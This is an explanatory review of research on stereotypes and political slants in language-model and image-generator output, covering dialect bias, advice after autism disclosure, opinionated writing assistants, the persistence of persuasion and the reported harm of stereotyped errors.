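Later models still produce stereotypes when they write freely. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the rest to the model. The researchers then looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

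lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

In one study, 247 people in Britain judged whether pairs of character attributes produced by language models reinforce harmful stereotypes. The pairs were statistically reliable and had a lift of at least 2, meaning that the two attributes appeared together at least twice as often as expected by chance. Every model produced between 20 and 45 pairs that the typical rater considered harmful, along with about 200 benign ones. All 23 models disproportionately put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 put Jewish characters in finance. More capable models did no better, even though the best ones get almost everything right on a standard multiple-choice test of bias. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful pairs, but an instruction to be diverse and inclusive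 did not.

Lift describes a tendency across many stories and can be high even when few stories show the stereotype. If 4% of all characters worked in finance, a lift of 2 would mean that 8% of Jewish characters did, and the other 92% would have different jobs. The raters judged pairs of traits, not stories, and were not asked whether the pairs hurt them. Most of the researchers work for Giskard AI, a company that sells tests of AI systems.

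### Hidden judgements about dialect

Some attitudes appear only when a prompt does not name the group. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, and to comparable texts in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts the models associated with the writer.

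Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The adjectives the models gave for writers of African American English were more negative than any human views of African Americans recorded in comparable experiments since 1933. When the researchers asked openly about Black people, most of the models gave favourable answers. Gupta's *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* gives ChatGPT's average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, as 1.3 for the open question and −1.2 for the dialect. In an invented murder case, models chose the death penalty for about 28% of defendants who used African American English and 23% of those who used standard English.

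Post-training had evidently suppressed the open prejudice but not the hidden one. But the adjectives would not normally be seen by the person they described. An employer who used such a model to sort applicants could seriously harm an applicant who never read a hostile word. A user who types in the dialect would encounter the prejudice only if it also changed the tone or content of the chatbot's replies, which this test did not measure.

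*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports a different form of the test on three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, by small to moderate amounts. The gap in perceived articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the differences within pairs, a measure not directly comparable with a *d* between two separate groups. The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both tweets side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants, and for DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average.

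*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models, some from 2025. Given the opening of a tweet in African American English, all six tended to give a higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in the writer's dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". A chatbot with this tendency may replace users' dialect when it edits or continues their text. The tendency does not necessarily reflect contempt, and part of it may be a preference for machine-written text, because another model wrote the standard English versions. Neither study tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

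### Advice that changes with a diagnosis

The audit closest to the flatmate case is that of Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, who studied what happens when a user discloses autism. They started from 12 stereotypes of autistic people and built everyday dilemmas around them, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered 120 versions of each dilemma with and without a statement like "I am autistic". They also answered versions in which the user claimed the stereotyped trait itself, such as being introverted, or its opposite. This produced 345,000 answers. The researchers measured the effect of disclosure as

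gap = difference between the two shares of answers recommending an option ÷ the larger share

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation in 74.4% of answers to users who disclosed that they were autistic and 15.5% of answers to other users. All six models shifted in this direction, and on average disclosure made them about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining. Most also steered autistic users toward familiar choices and away from dates and confrontations. Disclosure hardly affected advice on dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness or honesty.

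Stereotypes explain only part of the change in advice. If the models had just treated autistic users as introverted or obsessive, disclosing autism should have changed the advice most in the same dilemmas where those traits did. But the two effects were only weakly correlated, with model averages between 0.01 and 0.33. General caution toward anyone who mentions a diagnosis may account for much of the rest. Users also want some change, since few would mention their autism if they expected the chatbot to ignore it.

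The researchers then interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the advice. One was furious at an answer that discouraged asking someone out and thought such advice could do real damage, while another felt it made some sense. A third welcomed the caution because being pushed could lead to burnout. The paper's title quotes a participant's reaction to the cold tone of one answer. Another participant assumed from the bar charts that the models were condescending, but changed their mind after reading a model's explanation, which was about the user's comfort. Most said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice.

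The participants' anger is a sign of experiential harm. But they were reacting to examples that the researchers had selected, not to answers about their own lives, and two of them had never used a chatbot. Eleven interviews are also too few to establish how common each reaction is. Still, the same answer offended one person and reassured another, so counting changed answers is a poor way to measure how often users are harmed.

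### Slant in edited posts

Users may also pass on a model's attitude under their own names. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing, and the slant was the change in score. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more supportive of feminism and abortion and less supportive of atheism. The other models showed broadly similar slants, which the researchers think may reflect overlapping training data.

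These unsolicited slants may not be opinions. Gemma moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a tendency towards positive wording than a political view. Across models and topics, the slant correlated only moderately (0.41) with the views in the models' answers to direct questions.

An instruction can create a slant too. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and had Grok explain 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Its claims supported the post 35% of the time when the post favored abortion rights and most of the time when the post opposed them. One of the four guidelines asked for "based" insights that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant.

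Small slants could add up if people influence one another. In the researchers' mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their initial view, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of their contacts. Each edit keeps a share *m* of the original opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own position. If everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn, and has as much influence on others as others have on them, then

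long-run shift in average opinion = shift from a single edit × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the long-run shift is about 1.9 times the shift from a single round of editing. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of people used the tool, it was up to 8.9 times as large. Both results depend on the assumption that people move toward the opinions they read, and the simulations cannot test that assumption.

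## Experiments on whether users take over a model's views

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether people adopt the opinions in a model's text by giving some people a slanted model and others a neutral one or none at all, then comparing their views. People usually move toward the model's views by a small or moderate amount, mostly without noticing. However, nearly all of these experiments used a slant that the researchers had added themselves, and most measured its effect within minutes.

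### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The first large experiment tested a writing assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 when they paused, and could accept them word by word. The software added an instruction they could not see to each request, to explain why social media is good or, for another group, why it is bad. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

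Sentences written with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those by unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant roughly doubled arguments that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, because people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant more closely. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still affected people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

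A survey after the task is better evidence about opinions, because people could not save time on it by accepting suggestions. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said in the survey that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. The effects were small, at *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% found the suggestions unbalanced when they matched their own view, rising to 30% when they opposed it.

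Jakesch and colleagues asked for participants' opinions only after the task, because people who have just stated a view may cling to it. They also asked afterwards what participants had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable on average, but the data can't show which participants changed their minds.

Four of the five researchers took part in a larger follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote an essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. A second group saw phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third read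 a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. In the survey that followed, the researchers hid the question about testing among unrelated ones so that participants would not guess the purpose.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading a list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. This group was self-selected, but that probably made a shift toward the assistant harder to find. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so most of those who accepted none were probably opponents.

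In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before the writing task, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them received suggestions from GPT-4 with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. These participants moved from their earlier position toward the one the suggestions favored, while those who wrote without the assistant did not move.

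About three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the suggestions were biased and told others straight afterwards, but both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who got no warning. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

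Dolan reports that the researchers have three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The experiments could not distinguish between these. Ordinary persuasion, in which a series of good arguments wins the reader over, fits the results less well, because Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant's influence was already present in people's first sentence and did not build up as they wrote.

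Any of the three could operate if the woman with schizophrenia used such an assistant to write to her flatmates and it kept suggesting sentences about how her medication keeps the flatmates safe. She might come to believe that she needs to reassure them. None of these experiments covered a case like this, though, and people may hold beliefs about themselves more firmly than opinions about school tests.

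### Asking a slanted chatbot

Chatbots that answer questions can have a similar effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants did two tasks in random order. In one, they asked the chatbot about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The researchers did not mention that the chatbot might be slanted. In the conversations about political topics, 81% of opening messages just asked what the topic was, so most people wanted information rather than an opinion.

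With some exceptions, members of both parties moved toward the chatbot's side, even when that side conflicted with their party's usual position. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking with the liberal version, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. But the conservative version did not make Republicans significantly more favourable to conservative topics, perhaps because they already favoured them.

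The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative version wrote more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version more about fairness. Even if most of what such a chatbot writes is true, a reader would still get a one-sided picture.

Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people who talked with a slanted version recognised the slant, but found no sign that recognising it protected them. This result is weak by itself, because the sample was small and people who spot a slant may differ from those who don't. The follow-up to Jakesch's experiment provides better evidence, because it assigned warnings at random and the warnings failed. People who said they knew more than average about AI shifted somewhat less on a few measures, but this too is only a correlation.

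### Learning a machine's errors

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in all. The first tasks had correct answers, unlike opinions about budgets, where a change need not be a mistake.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The program exaggerated the lean because the human answers were inconsistent. When a program cannot predict individual answers well, it can gain accuracy by favoring the more common one. To check this, the researchers trained the program on correct answers with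 a 3% lean toward "sad", and it reproduced the 3% lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. Liu and colleagues found that language models exaggerate survey opinions in a comparable way.

Another 50 people judged new sets of faces, saw the program's answer after each judgement, and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the program, 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and 61.4% by the last part of the session. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answers for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied its answers.

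When people saw other humans' answers, they did not become more biased. But those answers, about 55% of which were "sad", were also less biased than the program's. Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with the labels swapped to find out whether the source or the content mattered.

| Who produced the answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers, in percentage points |
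|---|---|---|---|
| Program | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Program | Human | 17% | 3.9 |
| Humans | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| Humans | Human | 11% | 0.9 (not significant) |

People's willingness to defer depended mostly on whether the other party was labelled as an AI. When they thought they were dealing with an AI, they changed their answer about a third of the time, regardless of who had actually answered. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the content, though the label's effect is less certain because it appeared only in how the bias grew over the session, not in its overall level. Treating the program as the better judge could also be reasonable, since computers are often good at such tasks.

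An AI label may matter less when people already have views on the subject. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, had 122 Spanish speakers rate statements about men and women, half of them stereotypes taken from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that some of the statements came from AI did not change how much they agreed with the stereotypes, and the typical rating stayed at the midpoint of the scale. But participants did not know which statements came from AI, so they could not easily have given those statements more or less credit. The experiment also did not test whether reading the stereotypes changed anyone's views.

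In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm gave answers about 25 points too high. After working with it, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6, so they took over only a small part of its error. An algorithm that was always correct reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

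### Pictures of people at work

The last main experiment in the series used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, without instructing it to be biased. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. The researchers showed participants these images, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after viewing them, participants picked which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

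This is one of the few experiments with a bias that nobody added on purpose, although the model generates images, not text. It involved only 100 people, who made their second set of choices in the same session. The images may have changed their beliefs about financial managers, or only made white men come to mind more easily.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied a stereotype in online images, which show women as younger than men across occupations even though the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. In their experiment, 459 Americans used Google Images. One group searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, and then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The other group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimates.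 For a given occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man.

That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose them. Someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may be more likely to pick a picture of a young woman. People who saw no pictures of occupations also gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they believed to be mostly female. This gap was 0.84 years larger among people who had searched for pictures, which is a better estimate of what the search added. People who had not searched for occupations also preferred younger hires in occupations they associated with women, so that preference is not an effect of the images.

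Most of these pictures presumably came from human-made web pages, so the experiment is better evidence about stereotypes on the web than about AI. Guilbeault and colleagues also found the age stereotype in CVs that ChatGPT wrote, but that audit involved no users.

### A worked example: career plans for men and women

A small experiment on student writing shows how researchers calculate the transfer of a stereotype, and how much the result depends on the comparison. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of a fictional student and asked them to write a career plan of at least 200 words. Each biography had two versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI. Others used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, which had been given either a neutral instruction or one to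 steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs.

A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic, meaning that it describes independence, goals or achievement, or as communal, meaning that it describes warmth or cooperation. From these labels the researchers calculated

agency score of an essay = agentic sentences ÷ all sentences

agency gap = average score of essays about men − average score of essays about women

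They also counted how often the recommended job matched the stereotype for the person's gender, calling a job stereotypical if more than 60% of Americans who do it are of that gender.

| Condition | Agency score, men | Agency score, women | Gap | Job matched stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

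In a 20-sentence plan, students without AI would write about 15 agentic sentences for a man and just under 13 for a woman. Students using the biased model would write between 14 and 15 for a man but fewer than 10 for a woman, so the model widened the gap almost entirely by reducing agentic language about women. As a share of sentences, the gap was 0.242 with the biased model, 0.117 without AI and 0.032 with the neutral model. The biased model therefore added 0.125 to the gap compared with no AI, and 0.210 compared with the neutral model. The second comparison is the better test of the model's bias because both groups had an assistant.

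The gap of 0.242 is equivalent to a *d* of 1.5, since the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16. That *d* is not comparable to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found, because it measures the difference between essays about men and essays about women within one group of students, rather than how far the model changed anyone's opinion.

Students with the neutral model stereotyped less than students with no AI, which goes against the idea that models simply add prejudice, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. The gap in agentic language between men and women was 0.085 smaller with the neutral model, and 0.074 of this came from less agentic language about men, while women's scores rose by only 0.012. With about 20 essays in each cell, the estimates for the two gaps overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. The job recommendations did not differ significantly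 either. The neutral model seems to have had the same default for everybody, since 62% of men and 60% of women in that group got a recommendation for a typically male job. It was also instructed to avoid gender stereotypes, so it was not a chatbot with its ordinary settings.

None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual. But their essays are poor evidence of what they believed. They wrote about a fictional student, in one sitting and with the model's help, and some of the model's wording may have stayed in the text without affecting what they thought.

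Hossain and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to a null result. Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) had students write peer reviews in German with an AI assistant and found no significant gender bias in the assistant's suggestions or the students' reviews. Hossain and colleagues think the assistant had no bias to pass on, and their own result supports this reading. The null result still counts against a simple version of the harm claim, because a model trained on human text showed no measurable bias in that task. Hossain and colleagues also cite work by Baumler and Daumé, in which stereotypes persisted in co-written stories even when the model suggested words that went against them. People bring their own stereotypes to their writing, as the gap of 0.117 without any AI also indicates.

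### From installed to absorbed attitudes

Most of these experiments show that a slanted model can shift its users' views. Whether ordinary models do so depends on how slanted they are, and audits generally find milder and less consistent slants in unmodified models. Jakesch and colleagues say they deliberately chose a strong slant to explore what was possible. Nobody has measured how the effect on users grows with the size of the slant, so we can't estimate the effect of a milder slant simply by scaling down their result.

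*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a chatbot's own slant. In the experiment, 1,912 people read GPT-4o or Wikipedia summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments (press release, *AI biases can influence people's perception of history*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*, GPT-4o's default summaries led readers to more liberal opinions than the Wikipedia entries did, although nobody had told the model to take a side. Karell calls the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but adds that they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts.

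This is good evidence that a model's default wording can move opinions. It does not show that GPT-4o's summary was the slanted one, because Wikipedia's choice of facts could slant the other way. It also does not show where the slant came from. Digital Watch attributes it to the training data, but *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, points at least partly to post-training. In simulated votes, base models chose Joe Biden less often than the versions trained to follow instructions. A political slant that developers add in post-training could influence readers just as much, but the model would not have absorbed it from the web.

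Fisher and colleagues may have found a default slant by accident. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, their neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. But the experiment had no comparison group that read about the topics without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot was slanted or people liked the policies better once they understood them.

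All of this evidence concerns politics, gender roles or perception. Readers may resist contempt more than the views tested here because it is easier to recognise, or less if it comes as kind advice. None of these experiments gave people with a mental illness demeaning text about mental illness and then measured what they believed.

### How long the shifts last

The writing experiments and those of Fisher and of Glickman and Sharot followed people only over the short term. Some studies of chatbots that researchers told to persuade people include follow-ups, which show that political opinions drift back at different speeds.

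In experiments with conversations of a few minutes, part of the models' effect on users' attitudes lasted for weeks or months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with GPT-4o for nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for immigration. The effect was 0.363 scale points at first and 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later. The effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. In a separate test with charity donations, the researchers no longer detected an effect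 on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

Changes in moral views have faded less, but the studies are small and the follow-up periods short. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a model that favoured moral rules with one that favoured the best overall consequences. Two weeks later, participants still leaned toward the principles of the model they had talked with. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect at two weeks, no smaller than at first. But that follow-up included only about 45 people, and the difference was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers. People may also remember their earlier answers for two weeks and repeat them to be consistent.

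A single conversation therefore seems to leave a trace for weeks, and only a faint one after several months. Regular use could keep renewing it. Suppose that one conversation a month moves a person by one point and that 40% of any shift survives until the next conversation. The total would then level off at

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points

This assumes every conversation shifts a person's views as much as the first, which is unlikely once they have largely adopted the chatbot's view. More frequent conversations would raise the total, and contact with other opinions would lower it. The calculation also uses the survival rate for deliberate persuasion. A mild default slant may fade faster, since it gives people fewer arguments to remember, or it may last longer, since people do not notice it and have no reason to argue back.

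### When a changed opinion is a harm

These experiments measured opinions, wording, budgets and guesses about strangers, and none recorded suffering. An ethics board exempted the experiment by Fisher and colleagues as a "benign behavioral intervention", and no participants withdrew when the researchers told them about the slant at the end. This is weak evidence that the influence did not upset people, since the topics were deliberately mild and the researchers did not measure distress.

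Whether a change of opinion harms someone depends on what the person now believes and what follows from it. When people worked with Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm, their own judgments improved. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate and had not faded after 14 days. Most people would call this lasting change an improvement, even though an AI caused it.

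The clearest candidates for harm are false beliefs that lead people to treat others worse. If pictures of white men make a recruiter less likely to consider a Black woman as a financial manager, she may lose a job, while the recruiter may feel no distress. Wang and colleagues would call this pragmatic harm, and they found little of it in their own experiments. Glickman and Sharot measured a change in people's guesses about who holds such a job, but their study involved no hiring decisions.

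A change of belief is more likely to harm a person when the belief is about them. The experiments on opinions are relevant to the second stage of the four-stage model of internalised stigma, agreement with the stereotype. They make it plausible that a chatbot could lead the woman with schizophrenia to agree slightly more that people like her are dangerous, particularly if she wrote about the subject with its help. They don't show that she would then apply the belief to herself, and the Germanwings film that Goepfert and colleagues showed to patients had no significant effect of that kind.

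Some people would object to this influence whatever its content, because a chatbot that changes someone's opinion without their noticing interferes with their ability to make up their own mind. People can't weigh a slant they don't notice, and the failed warnings suggest that even knowing about it gives little protection.

People have always adopted opinions from friends, teachers and newspapers without noticing. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News, an American television channel, persuaded 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, and few would describe those viewers as psychologically injured. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found that chatbots had no detectably greater effect than human persuasion. Unlike a partisan channel, a chatbot is often used as a source of neutral information, which may make a hidden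 slant more objectionable. But a chatbot can wrong its users in this way without making them feel any worse, so the objection gives little support to a claim about psychological harm.

Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania", and a shift in views too small to matter to any one voter could change a close result. This would damage the public's control over its government, but it need not cause psychological harm to the voters who shifted, who might be pleased with the outcome.

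## Experiments on people whom the output demeans

Three studies measured hurt more directly than the experiments on opinions did, in people whose group a machine's output stereotyped, insulted or served poorly. In all three, these people reported unpleasant feelings during the session. But only one study used a language model, and its participants were trying to get the model to insult their group. None of the studies followed people beyond the session, so nobody knows how long the feelings lasted.

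### Stereotyped mistakes in a photo search

Photo search on phones sometimes returns pictures that don't contain the object the person searched for. Wang and colleagues studied errors of this kind that follow a gender stereotype, such as a search for "oven" that returns pictures of women with no oven in them.

Researchers often rely on their own intuition to decide what counts as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues instead asked 80 people about 80 everyday objects. Only 13 objects, including handbags, ties and trucks, seemed stereotypically male or female to more than half of the people asked. Nobody linked keyboards with either sex, although earlier work had treated a program's tendency to wrongly detect keyboards near men as an example of bias. Some output that audits count as stereotyped may therefore not seem stereotyped to the people who see it.

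The researchers then tested for pragmatic harm, a change in how people think about or treat the stereotyped group. They showed 600 people a page of eight search results and asked them to imagine that the photos were their own. Three of the results were mistakes, and the researchers randomly assigned which kind each person saw. In one version, the software had wrongly detected ovens in pictures of women. The other versions had ovens wrongly detected in pictures of men, which goes against the stereotype, or bowls in pictures of women, which has little to do with any stereotype. The correct pictures all contained both an oven and a bowl, so the researchers could change the search word without changing those pictures. They also ran the test with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

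Participants then estimated who does more of the homemaking, rated women's warmth and competence, and reported how much respect, pity, disgust or envy they felt toward women. They also tagged and captioned new pictures. This tested behaviour realistically, because online workers like these supply many of the labels used to train image software, and a biased caption could pass the stereotype on to a later system. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

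That makes a large immediate effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. With about 200 people in each group, an effect of *d* = 0.2, roughly the size Jakesch and colleagues found for writing assistants, would reach significance only about half the time, and less often after such a correction. Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects build up slowly and from many sources, which one page of search results can't reproduce.

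People did report experiential harm, meaning bad feelings. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of mistake, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated mistakes that follow a stereotype 0.62 points higher than neutral ones. In another experiment, with a wider range of objects, 300 people rated how much the mistakes made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed, and the gap was 0.50 points. Women reacted more strongly than men. The table shows how much more harm each sex reported from mistakes that follow a stereotype than from neutral ones, in points on the same scale.

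| Compared with | Experiment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mistakes | 100 people | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Neutral mistakes | 300 people | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 100 people | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 300 people | 0.25 | −0.34 |

These are modest differences. A gap of 0.62 points is about 7% of the scale, and the largest gap among women is about 12%.

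It's also doubtful that someone using the software would feel the same. Each person judged several kinds of mistake, which makes the contrast between the mistakes more obvious than it would be in a real search. Wang and colleagues compare the experience to reading about such mistakes in the news, hearing of them from a friend or noticing a pattern oneself. In the smaller experiment they also asked about harm to society, and the answers correlated extremely closely with those about personal harm, so some people who called a mistake personally harmful may have meant that they disapproved of it.

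### Whether to take reports of harm at face value

In the larger experiment, men reported more harm from mistakes that go against a stereotype than from those that follow one. This difference is due to things people wear, such as lipstick and football helmets, which made up 13 of the 40 stereotyped objects. For the other objects, men rated the two kinds of mistake about the same, while women rated those that follow the stereotype 0.49 points worse. Compared with those objects, wearable ones shifted ratings toward greater harm from mistakes that go against the stereotype, by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women. As a result, men rated wrongly detecting lipstick on a man nearly a full point worse than wrongly detecting it on a woman, while women rated it only about 0.2 points worse.

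Wang and colleagues suggest that such mistakes threaten a masculinity that men feel they have to keep proving, or that the reaction reflects hostility toward transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give these complaints less weight, and reported harm "cannot be the sole guide" to which errors to fix. Designers have to decide how much weight to give the complaints, because a change that makes software less likely to detect lipstick in pictures of women will usually affect pictures of men as well.

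The argument depends on knowing why the men objected, but the experiment didn't measure their views on masculinity or transgender people. Designers who discount complaints based on guesses about motives could discount almost anyone's, though counting every complaint equally would let hostility toward a group influence how software portrays it.

Motives matter less to whether output hurts people, because a man upset by the lipstick is upset whatever his reason. His reason matters more in deciding whether the output wrongs him, and no one can decide that from the ratings alone. People also disagree about who suffers. When participants in the first study explained why a stereotype was harmful and named a victim, women named women 79% of the time and men named women 67% of the time. The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about cautious advice.

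### A voice assistant that fails to understand

Output can make people feel demeaned even when it expresses no view of them. Earlier research found that speech recognition from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) cites this research and examines how such errors affect the speaker.

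The researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology, and told them that they would be evaluating a new assistant. Over a video call, each participant made 14 requests, such as asking for the weather or for a song by Lionel Richie. There was no working assistant. The researchers played prepared replies in a computer-generated voice, and randomly assigned each participant to hear either one wrong reply or five. Typically the voice said that it hadn't understood, or it announced a song by Adele instead. The researchers had planned the errors in advance, so they didn't depend on how participants spoke.

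Black participants whose assistant made five mistakes were more self-conscious afterwards than those whose assistant made one. They also had a less positive mood, lower individual self-esteem, and a lower opinion of the social groups they belonged to. White participants' answers hardly differed, except that their individual self-esteem was also lower after five mistakes, though by less than among Black participants. Black participants' average rating of the assistant fell from 5.30 with one mistake to 4.46 with five. White participants rated it 4.77 with one mistake and 5.06 with five, a difference that chance could explain.

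Random assignment makes this good evidence that the extra mistakes affected Black participants. The contrast with white participants is harder to explain, because race can't be assigned at random. Drawing on research about microaggressions, Wenzel et al. suggest that a Black speaker may connect the failure with a long history of people treating Black people's speech as deficient, while a white speaker is more likely to blame something else. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on speech-recognition bias, describes interviews and surveys consistent with this explanation. African American users reported frustration and resignation, and felt that developers hadn't designed the technology for them.

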